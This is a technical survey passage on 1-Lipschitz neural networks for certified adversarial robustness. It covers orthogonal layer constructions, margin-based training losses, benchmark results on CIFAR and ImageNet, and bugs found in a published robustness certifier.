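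Only a square matrix can preserve the length of both inputs and gradients. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must lose some of the input, although it can still preserve the length of gradients. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) kept its convolutions square by adding zero-valued channels to the image at the start and discarding surplus channels later.

### Penalising departures from orthogonality

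Brau and colleagues sort the available methods by where they impose the constraint: in the loss, in the layer or in the optimiser. Moustapha Cisse and colleagues put it in the loss. Their Parseval networks (2017) add a penalty for each weight matrix,

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² here means the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Its gradient is 2βW(WᵀW − I), so one gradient step on the penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both at ½, replaces W by

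W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

The Björck–Bowie iteration, a 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, changes each singular value σ of W to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. A value of 0 stays at 0. Values above √5 diverge, so implementations first rescale W to a norm of at most 1.

Running the iteration to convergence after every weight update takes too much computation. In practice, the weights settle where the penalty balances the classification loss. Suppose a layer has a single weight w and the classification loss pushes it upwards with a constant force of 0.2β. The two balance when 2βw(w² − 1) = 0.2β, which gives w ≈ 1.047. Across fifty such layers, the weights multiply to about 10.

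The penalty needs only a few extra matrix products per update, but it does not guarantee a bound on any layer's norm. A certificate still requires bounding each layer's norm after training and using the product of those bounds as L. The appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* excludes two methods from the comparison because they constrain the network only during training.

### Computing the weights from free parameters

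A parameterisation makes the constraint hold for every value of the trainable parameters. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer applies W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula that always returns a 1-Lipschitz matrix. After training, most methods compute W once and store it.

| Method | Formula for W | Result | Approximation in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | Largest singular value 1 | Power iteration can leave it slightly above 1 |
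| Björck iteration | Repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), starting from θ | Orthogonal in the limit | Stops after a few steps |
| Matrix exponential | exp(A), with A = θ − θᵀ | Orthogonal | Truncated series |
| Cayley map | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | Orthogonal | Rounding only |
| Polar factor | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Orthogonal | Newton iteration for the root |
| Cholesky | θL⁻ᵀ, with θᵀθ = LLᵀ | Orthogonal | A stabilising term can leave values just below 1 |
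| Block reflector | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal | Rounding only |
| AOL | θD, with D diagonal | Largest singular value at most 1 | Rounding only |

Spectral normalisation is the simplest of these and usually the loosest. It turns diag(2, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.25), so the second direction still shrinks. It takes little compute because the weights barely change between updates, so the program can store the vector from the previous power iteration and run a single new step from it. The final certificate needs a more careful bound, since power iteration approaches the norm from below.

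Stopping the Björck iteration early is safer because if all singular values start between 0 and 1, they stay in that range at every step. According to the appendix, three steps are often enough during training, and about 15 give a good approximation for later use.

A block reflector flips the directions spanned by the columns of θ and leaves directions orthogonal to them unchanged. The reflector is useful only if θ has fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ always gives −I.

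*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduces the AOL formula, which divides column i of θ by the square root of Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij. Let S be the diagonal matrix of these sums. Each diagonal entry of S − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so this symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Therefore ‖θv‖² ≤ vᵀSv for every v, and rescaling θ to θD, with D = S^(−1/2), gives a norm of at most 1. The square root is necessary because dividing by the sums themselves would turn 0.1·I into 10·I.

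Training moves an AOL layer's matrix toward orthogonality, although AOL doesn't require it. Prach and Lampert examined part of the Jacobian J of a trained convolution and found that most off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ were close to zero. A few were clearly nonzero, so some pairs of columns were still far from perpendicular.

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) used the Cholesky method for large residual dense layers at the end of a network. They describe this as an especially effective way to add capacity, since Lipschitz-constrained networks tend to underfit.

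### A 2 × 2 example

Let θ have rows (3, 0.2) and (0.7, −1). Then A = θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). It is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The matrix I − A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and (I + A)⁻¹ has the same rows divided by 1.25. Their product is the Cayley map of A:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

Both columns have length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so W is orthogonal. If a gradient step raises the entry 0.7 in θ to 0.9, the formula gives rows (0.342, 0.940) and (−0.940, 0.342), which also form an orthogonal matrix. The formula gives an orthogonal matrix of any size, because transposing W turns I − A into I + A and vice versa, so the factors cancel in WᵀW.

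The exponential also gives an orthogonal matrix, since exp(A)ᵀ = exp(−A) is the inverse of exp(A). For the same A it is a rotation by 0.5 radians. A program has to cut off the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which can push the Lipschitz constant above one. If the off-diagonal entries of A are −1 and 1, the first three terms multiply every vector's length by 1.118, the first four by 0.972, and the first five by 0.994.

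Both maps can only produce matrices with determinant 1. In two dimensions these are the rotations, so neither map can reach a reflection.

### Keeping the optimiser on the orthogonal matrices

The third approach trains W directly but changes the update rule so that W stays orthogonal. For the W in the example, if the loss falls at rate 1 as the top-left entry rises, the gradient G has −1 in that position and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary step with learning rate 0.1 raises the entry from 0.6 to 0.7. The singular values become 1.081 and 0.981, so the layer is no longer 1-Lipschitz.

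A manifold method first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality:

g = G − W · ½(WᵀG + GᵀW).

This is the projection of G onto the tangent space, the set of directions in which W can start to move without changing WᵀW. A straight step along g would still leave the orthogonal matrices slightly, because the set is curved. The method therefore follows with a retraction, which maps the step back onto the set. One choice is

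W_new = W · exp(−αWᵀg),

where α is the learning rate. In the example, Wᵀg has rows (0, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0), so the exponential is a rotation by 0.04 radians. The new W has rows (0.632, 0.775) and (−0.775, 0.632). The top-left entry rises by 0.032 instead of 0.1, and W remains orthogonal. The Cayley map and the polar factor can also serve as retractions.

Manifold methods do their extra work once per update, whereas a parameterisation is part of the network, so training must evaluate it in every forward pass and differentiate through it in every backward pass. The main drawback of manifold methods is that they work on matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the resulting convolution 1-Lipschitz.

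### Activations that preserve gradients

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets the gradient to zero for every inactive neuron. MaxMin avoids this by sorting pairs of values, so that (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). GroupSort does the same with larger groups. Sorting only reorders the coordinates, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix at almost every input and the gradient keeps its length.

The absolute value works too, because its slope is 1 or −1. MaxMin is an absolute value between two rotations. Rotating (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the maximum and minimum of a and b.

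A 1-Lipschitz network can be unable to fit its data well. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that fitting the training set generally seems harder for these networks than generalising from it. It proposes an activation that rises, falls and rises again, always with slope 1 or −1, as a more expressive alternative to MaxMin.

### Residual layers

A residual block x + g(x) can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz. The simplest fix is a weighted average αx + (1 − α)g(x) with α between 0 and 1, but this can lose all information about the input. For example, if α = ½ and g(x) = −x, the output is always zero.

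The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), is a better solution:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Each neuron's output changes by some fraction between 0 and 1 of the change in its input. Put these fractions on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. The change in the layer's output is then

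(I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀΛW) Δx.

The symmetric matrix WᵀΛW has eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single weight of 1 and no bias, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which preserves gradients even though it uses ReLU.

CPL is sensitive to errors in the spectral norm estimate. If power iteration returns a value 2.5 per cent too low, the most negative eigenvalue can reach −1.104. The layer then exceeds its bound by 10 per cent, whereas a spectrally normalised layer with the same error would exceed it by 2.6 per cent.

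The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), avoids power iteration. It replaces ‖W‖² with a separate number for each neuron, Σ_j |WWᵀ|_ij · q_i/q_j, where the q values are positive and trainable. When every q is 1, this is the AOL sum for Wᵀ, and the same argument shows that it is large enough to keep the layer 1-Lipschitz.

### Convolutions

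Reshaping a convolution kernel into a matrix and making that matrix orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring positions share pixels. One group of methods solves this by constructing a special kernel. BCOP builds a k × k kernel from small orthogonal pieces, using 2k − 1 matrices that it orthogonalises by Björck iteration. AOL computes its column sums from the kernel convolved with itself. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to a skew-symmetric kernel, so a single layer performs several convolutions.

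The other group works in the frequency domain, where a circular convolution is a separate matrix for each frequency. Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley map to each matrix, while LOT, by Xu and colleagues, takes each matrix's polar factor. Both methods give a layer that is orthogonal up to numerical error. However, the corresponding kernel would be as large as the image, so the network must transform every input to the frequency domain and back, even after training.

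A method called ECO is meant to avoid those transforms by converting its frequency-domain weights back into an ordinary kernel. Prach and colleagues tested the released code in their network, found by power iteration that individual layers did not have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and left the method out.

SOC has a smaller mismatch between theory and code. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, note that SOC's proofs assume circular padding while its implementation pads the image with zeros, and they say the effect is hard to determine. The mismatch should be harmless for the original implementation with stride 1, because zero padding keeps some rows and the matching columns of a larger skew-symmetric matrix, which leaves a smaller matrix that is also skew-symmetric. The exponential of this smaller matrix is therefore orthogonal, apart from the error introduced by truncating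 the series.

### What the layers cost

Published results for these layers were hard to compare because each paper used its own architecture and training time. Prach and colleagues gave seven methods the same convolutional design, loss and optimiser, and limited each method's training time rather than its number of epochs (passes through the training data). Before training, they measured how many epochs each method could complete on CIFAR-10 in two hours on one A100 GPU.

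| Layer | Epochs, about 6 million parameters | Epochs, about 100 million parameters | Work per layer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 797 | 194 | Two convolutions |
| AOL | 763 | 83 | One convolution |
| SLL | 703 | 79 | Two convolutions |
| SOC | 336 | 77 | Series of 12 terms |
| Cayley | 214 | 17 | Fourier transforms and matrix products |
| BCOP | 125 | 24 | One convolution |
| LOT | 68 | None reported | Fourier transforms and matrix products |

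CPL, AOL and SLL, the fastest layers to train, guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 but not orthogonality. Orthogonal layers take longer to train, and the frequency-domain methods slow down most as networks grow. CPL was about four times slower on the larger network than on the smaller one, and Cayley was about thirteen times slower. BCOP had fewer parameters than the other methods at the same width, so its results are not quite comparable with theirs.

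The methods differ even more in memory use. For the earlier example of a 64-channel convolution on a 32 × 32 image, the leading terms in Prach and colleagues' formulas imply that transforming the 36,864 weights during training requires storing about 184,000 numbers with AOL, about 6.3 million with Cayley, and about 168 million with LOT using ten Newton steps. After training, AOL, BCOP, CPL, SLL and SOC need no more memory than an ordinary convolution, while Cayley and LOT still store large frequency-domain matrices.

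Better implementations have made some of these methods faster. Singla and Feizi found that SOC can approximate its weight gradient with one calculation instead of one per convolution in the series. This cut the time per epoch from 156 to 106 seconds in a network with 41 SOC layers. Brau and colleagues' statement that a program cannot store SOC's kernel applies only to the original implementation. Orthogonium, an open-source library of 1-Lipschitz layers, combines the whole series into one larger kernel after each update. It also extends BCOP to strided, dilated and grouped convolutions. Boissin and colleagues report that this version takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

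Network size also explains part of the gap between old and new methods. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), which introduced the extended BCOP, reports that the original BCOP became competitive when its network grew from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters.

### Replacing convolutions with shifts

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed convolutions so that they could train every weight matrix on the orthogonal manifold. A convolution mixes information between channels and between positions. LipNeXt separates the two. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each pixel, and a fixed shift moves some channels by one pixel.

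A block adds a learned position signal p to its input X and then computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices, and S is the shift. By default, S moves one sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. With circular padding, pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite one, so S only rearranges values and preserves distances. Because of R, S shifts different combinations of channels in different blocks. Adding p and b does not affect the Lipschitz constant. The activation σ takes the absolute value of 75 per cent of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. At the end of the network, a pooling layer, also 1-Lipschitz, replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all positions.

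Removing the shift reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent. Shifting every channel also reduced accuracy, possibly because the network then loses information about where a feature was.

Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that a single-channel circular convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. This is true for a k × k kernel if the image has at least 2k − 1 pixels in each direction, but the paper omits that condition. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves distances but is not a shift. The omission does not affect the certificate, which only requires that shifts preserve distances.

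The optimiser is a manifold version of Adam, a standard training algorithm. A full matrix exponential at each update would take a lot of computation, but the steps are small at the learning rates that large models need. If the norm of the step matrix A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, the program uses only I + A + A²/2. It adds one or two more terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential when the norm is 1 or more. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

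The short series makes singular values slightly too large. In two dimensions, a rotation angle t gives √(1 + t⁴/4), which is at most 1.0000002 under the 0.05 limit. This excess never cancels, so 5,000 updates could raise a singular value by 0.1 per cent in the worst case. A 32-block network applies about 96 such matrices, and their product could then reach 1.10. LipNeXt removes the accumulated error at the end of each epoch by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The printed pseudocode omits the step that makes A skew-symmetric, although the equations in the text include it, so an implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would lose orthogonality much faster.

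On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors. BRONet, a network of block-reflector layers with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit format, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers at higher precision. But rounding to bfloat16 can change each number by up to 0.4 per cent, so the computed layers preserve distances only approximately. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

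### Attempts at Lipschitz attention

Hyunjik Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in attention scores with the negative squared distance between the query and the key, to give attention a finite Lipschitz constant. A distant token then gets so little weight that its size no longer matters. In the earlier example with tokens t, s and −s, this change lowers the slope at t = 0 from 67 to about 1 when s = 10, and the slope never exceeds about 1.65 for any s.

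This works only if queries and keys use the same weight matrix. Suppose the query weight is 1 and the key weight is −1, and the tokens are 100, −90 and −110. The first token then gives equal weight to the other two and almost none to itself, and its output changes about 200 times as fast as its input. Moving the last two tokens further apart makes the slope grow without limit. Even with shared weights, the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer.

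George Dasoulas and colleagues took a lighter approach and rescaled the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, by Xianbiao Qi and colleagues, replaces every part of a transformer that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. It uses scaled cosine similarity for the attention scores, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and puts weights on the residual branches. These changes make training more stable, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

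### How a violation shows

A layer can be 1-Lipschitz in theory but not in its implementation, and ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the difference. Prach and colleagues checked for this by passing a batch of images through the network and measuring, after each layer, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this number, so any rise proves a violation. The check found a violation in ECO, but it can miss others. For example, the layer diag(1.2, 0.5) has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 but reduces the spread of data that vary equally in both directions.

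Power iteration on each trained layer is a stronger test. It approaches the norm from below, so a result clearly above 1 proves a violation, but a result of 1 or less does not rule one out. For small images, a program can write the whole convolution as a matrix and compute all its singular values. Boissin and colleagues do this on 8 × 8 images and compare the results with faster methods that also work on large images. For activations and residual blocks, they compute Jacobians at random and optimised inputs.

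These tests revealed an error in the original code for the Householder activation, a published generalisation of MaxMin that reflects pairs of values. The code omitted a factor of 1/√2, so each activation layer had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1, and the product over ten layers could reach 32.

For some methods, Orthogonium's tests accept singular values that differ from 1 by up to 0.005. If the largest singular value in each of 50 layers exceeded 1 by that amount, their product could reach 1.28. A certificate computed with L = 1 could then overstate the radius by 28 per cent.

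## Training for wide margins and checking the result

When every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is M/√2, so it depends only on the margin M. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, largely determines how wide the margins become.

### Why an ordinary loss can leave small radii

In a training loss, M is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative for a misclassified image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's softmax probability. With two classes, it equals log(1 + e^(−M)).

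Training can lower this loss for an unconstrained network without making the network more robust. Multiplying the scores by 40 raises a margin of 0.1 to 4 and cuts the loss from 0.64 to 0.02, but the radius stays the same because L grows by the same factor. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, its scores cannot be scaled up this way, but the same problem arises if the training program multiplies them by 40 before the softmax. The loss is then almost zero for an image slightly on the right side of the decision boundary, and moving the boundary further away barely reduces the loss further.

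Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard for margin may give certificates that are correct but close to zero. This does not always happen. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a median certified radius of 0.258 after training with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. The median must refer to correctly classified images, since fewer than half of all test images have a certified radius of at least 0.141.

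Without any scaling, cross-entropy keeps widening margins with no target width. In the two-class case, its slope with respect to the margin M is −0.48 at M = 0.1 and still −0.20 at M = 1.4. Training therefore keeps widening the margins of images whose radius is already seven times the usual test radius of 0.141.

### Adding a target to the loss

A correctly classified image counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius ε if M is at least √2·L·ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

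max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the threshold is 0.2. The slope is −1 for images below it and 0 for images above it.

Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature is a smooth version of this. The program subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, computes cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this gives

t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)),

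whose slope with respect to M is −1/(1 + exp((M − m)/t)). The table shows the size of the slope for two images and a target of 0.2. The image with margin 0.1 has half the required radius, and the one with margin 0.4 has twice the required radius.

| Loss | Slope at margin 0.1 | Slope at margin 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, t = 1, no offset | 0.475 | 0.401 |
| Cross-entropy, t = 1, offset 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.450 |
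| Cross-entropy, t = 0.025, no offset | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| Cross-entropy, t = 0.025, offset 0.2 | 0.982 | 0.0003 |
| Hinge with threshold 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

At the low temperature, the offset makes the slope for the uncertified image 55 times larger, while the slope for the other image stays close to zero. At t = 1, the same offset has little effect. A designer therefore has to choose the offset and the temperature together.

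The loss approaches the hinge loss as t approaches zero. As t grows, the slope approaches ½ for both images, so training raises the average margin without giving more weight to images near the boundary. This fits what Brau and colleagues observed: a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly.

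GloRo, a method by Klas Leino and colleagues, builds the target into the classifier instead. It adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, then applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes. The extra class has the highest score exactly when the network cannot certify the input at radius ε. EMMA, a later method from some of the same researchers, sets a separate offset for each rival class based on the current image, so that training requires the full radius only against classes that are close.

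### Dividing a limited margin among the images

The Lipschitz constraint limits what a network can fit, so the network can't give every training image a wide margin. Certificate regularisation doesn't account for this limit. It subtracts γ·M from the cross-entropy of every correctly classified image, where M is the margin and γ is a fixed weight, so it rewards extra margin equally however large the margin already is. Lai and colleagues object that the slope of the added term jumps at M = 0 and that the term can dominate the rest of the loss.

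Their alternative, logit annealing, reduces the loss on images that already have a large margin:

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Here p is the softmax probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. The default values are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor (1 − p)^β lowers the slope from 0.50 to 0.07 at a margin of 2 and raises it from 0.92 to 1.26 at a margin of 0.2.

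On CIFAR-100, logit annealing raised the median radius from 0.258 to 0.284. Certificate regularisation reached 0.275 with a larger spread, because more of the gain went to images whose radii were already large. The differences are modest, and plain cross-entropy alone produced most of the radius.

Fazlyab and colleagues add the certified radius itself to the loss. Their method, dynamic margin maximisation, does not require a 1-Lipschitz network. For each rival class i it computes

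(true class's score − score of class i) / L_i,

where L_i bounds how fast this difference in scores can change with the input. The smallest of these ratios is a certified radius. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 1.0 with L_i = 5 and another by 0.8 with L_i = 2. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first rival limits the radius although it has the lower score. A loss that only compared scores would concentrate on the second rival.

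The minimum is not differentiable everywhere, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that never exceeds it. For ten classes, this function is at most 2.2/t below the minimum, where t is a sharpness setting. The loss penalises small values of the function for correctly classified images, and training can reduce the penalty by widening the lead or by lowering L_i. Training must recompute the bounds L_i as the weights change, so the method needs a Lipschitz bound that is tight and quick to compute.

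### Certified accuracy up to 2026

In 2021, Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter's Cayley network reached a certified robust accuracy of 61.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. Singla and Feizi raised the best result to 67.1 per cent in 2022. They replaced the final linear layer with a small nonlinear network and certified it separately, using a bound on its curvature. Since everything before it was 1-Lipschitz, a radius certified at its input also held for the original image. Adding depth lowered certified accuracy, from 67.1 per cent with 6 orthogonal convolutions to 65.5 per cent with 41.

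LiResNet, a residual network with 83 million parameters, later reached 69.8 per cent without extra training data. The table shows the two designs that followed, BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026), with LiResNet at radius 1 for comparison. All the figures come from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
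|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 36/255 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 36/255 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 36/255 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
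| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 36/255 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | No | 36/255 | 41.2 | 29.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
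| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Much of BRONet's improvement on ImageNet came from the loss. Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet, which had a certified accuracy of 35.3 per cent, and changed one component at a time. The logit annealing loss raised certified accuracy to 36.6 per cent, a different pooling layer raised it to 37.1, and the block reflector layers raised it to 37.6. On CIFAR-10, the loss raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at radius 36/255 and lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255. Differences that small may be noise, since the results are averages of three runs.

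Extra data had a larger effect. Lai and colleagues added images that diffusion models had generated to resemble the training set, using 4 million for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet. This raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7, 8.9 and 3.1 points respectively. These gains probably can't continue for long, because each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, according to a measurement by Prach and Lampert that Brau and colleagues cite.

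### What a billion parameters bought

At radius 36/255 on ImageNet, the LipNeXt model with two billion parameters had a certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when neither used extra data. With generated images, BRONet came within 0.5 points of that LipNeXt result, using less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hu and colleagues did not report an ImageNet result for LipNeXt with generated images, so it is unclear how much those images would improve it.

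The larger claim is an improvement of eight points at radius 1, where LipNeXt scored 22.4 per cent and LiResNet 14.2. However, the LiResNet model was about forty times smaller, and the comparison does not include BRONet. The result does show that large 1-Lipschitz networks keep improving with size, which earlier designs did not. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-block network in four steps, each of which doubled the number of parameters and added between 1.6 and 2.0 points at radius 1. Depth helped less, with no gain in certified accuracy beyond 64 blocks. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points.

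Larger networks mainly improved clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which margins keep growing on training images but shrink on new ones. With generated images added to the training data, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised accuracy at all four radii, by 4.5 points at radius 0 and 0.9 points at 108/255.

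### The cost in accuracy

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for radius 36/255 classifies 57.0 per cent of ImageNet test pictures correctly and certifies 41.2 per cent. The Lipschitz constraint lowers clean accuracy. Ordinary networks have exceeded 75 per cent on ImageNet since about 2015, with a small fraction of the parameters.

Training for a larger radius sacrifices more clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two ImageNet radii, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. Clean accuracy was 57.0 per cent for the model targeting 36/255 and 41.0 per cent for the model targeting 1. Older CIFAR-10 results show a similar trade-off between different designs, which ranking methods by a single radius hides. The largest AOL and CPL networks have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255, 64.0 and 64.4 per cent. At 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0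 per cent and CPL 33.0 per cent, but AOL's clean accuracy is 7 points lower.

Randomised smoothing currently certifies far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At radius 0.5, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported 49 per cent certified accuracy in 2019, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported 71 per cent in 2022, using a diffusion model to remove the noise before applying a large pretrained classifier. LipNeXt reached 41.2 per cent at a radius less than a third as large. Hu and colleagues compare the approaches only in words, noting that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images, and that its certificates can be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1 per cent. A Lipschitz certificate is the better choice when the answer must come from one evaluation or when even that failure rate is too high.

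### Checking the constant and attacking the model

All these accuracies hold only if L is a valid bound for the trained network, and some layers stop guaranteeing this during training. Lai and colleagues found that the Newton iteration in LOT stops producing orthogonal layers when its parameters are badly conditioned, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Starting from a commonly used random initialisation instead of the identity was enough to cause this.

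After training, the certifier should therefore compute an upper bound on each layer's norm from the stored weights and use the product as L, even if the network is designed to have L = 1. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration for this because, unlike power iteration, it bounds the norm from above. If the product exceeds 1, the certified radius shrinks but the certificate remains valid.

The calculation must also include any processing before the first layer. Many image programs subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by a standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies distances by 4, so a 1-Lipschitz network has L = 4 with respect to the original pixels.

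Another test is to run a strong attack on each test image, limited to changes smaller than the image's certified radius. A single success proves that the certificate is false and that the theory, the code or the arithmetic contains an error. The certificate may still be wrong if no attack succeeds.

### Errors in a published certifier

Such attacks exposed serious faults in the published code for GloRo. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, began with an ordinary network that classified 98.45 per cent of the MNIST handwritten digits correctly. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU between the layers, the two changes cancel, so the network's function and its true Lipschitz constant stay the same.

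A bug made the code compute a far smaller constant for the rescaled network, so it reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682 that the code had certified but that had adversarial examples within that radius. At most about 13 per cent of the test images could therefore have been robust at that radius. Someone could exploit the bug by publishing a fragile model that appears to have excellent certificates. Brau and colleagues mention this case in a discussion of floating-point arithmetic, but its cause was a coding error.

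The same program certified any output whose scores were all equal at every radius, although the margin, and therefore the correct radius, is zero. An attacker who knew the weights could use gradient descent to find an input with all scores at zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed this on models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

Their third finding was a true rounding failure. Computers store most real numbers approximately, so a correct formula can return a wrong result. For networks with extremely small weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would make the certified radius infinite. Squaring can cause such a failure. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the square of a weight of 10⁻²³ rounds to zero. If every weight in a layer is that small, a norm computed from the sum of squares is also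 zero. The network can still be sensitive, because large weights in the next layer can offset the small ones.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then every input within ε of any input producing that output gets the same predicted class. The proof covers the code itself, so it rules out the two bugs as well as the rounding failure.

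The program works in two stages. It first bounds the norm of every layer except the last from above. For each pair of classes i and j, it then combines these bounds with the last layer's weights, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' finer version of the radius. This gives L_ij, a bound on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. The program computes these values once and reuses them for every input. In the second stage, it certifies an output with winning class j if

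score of j − score of i > ε · L_ij

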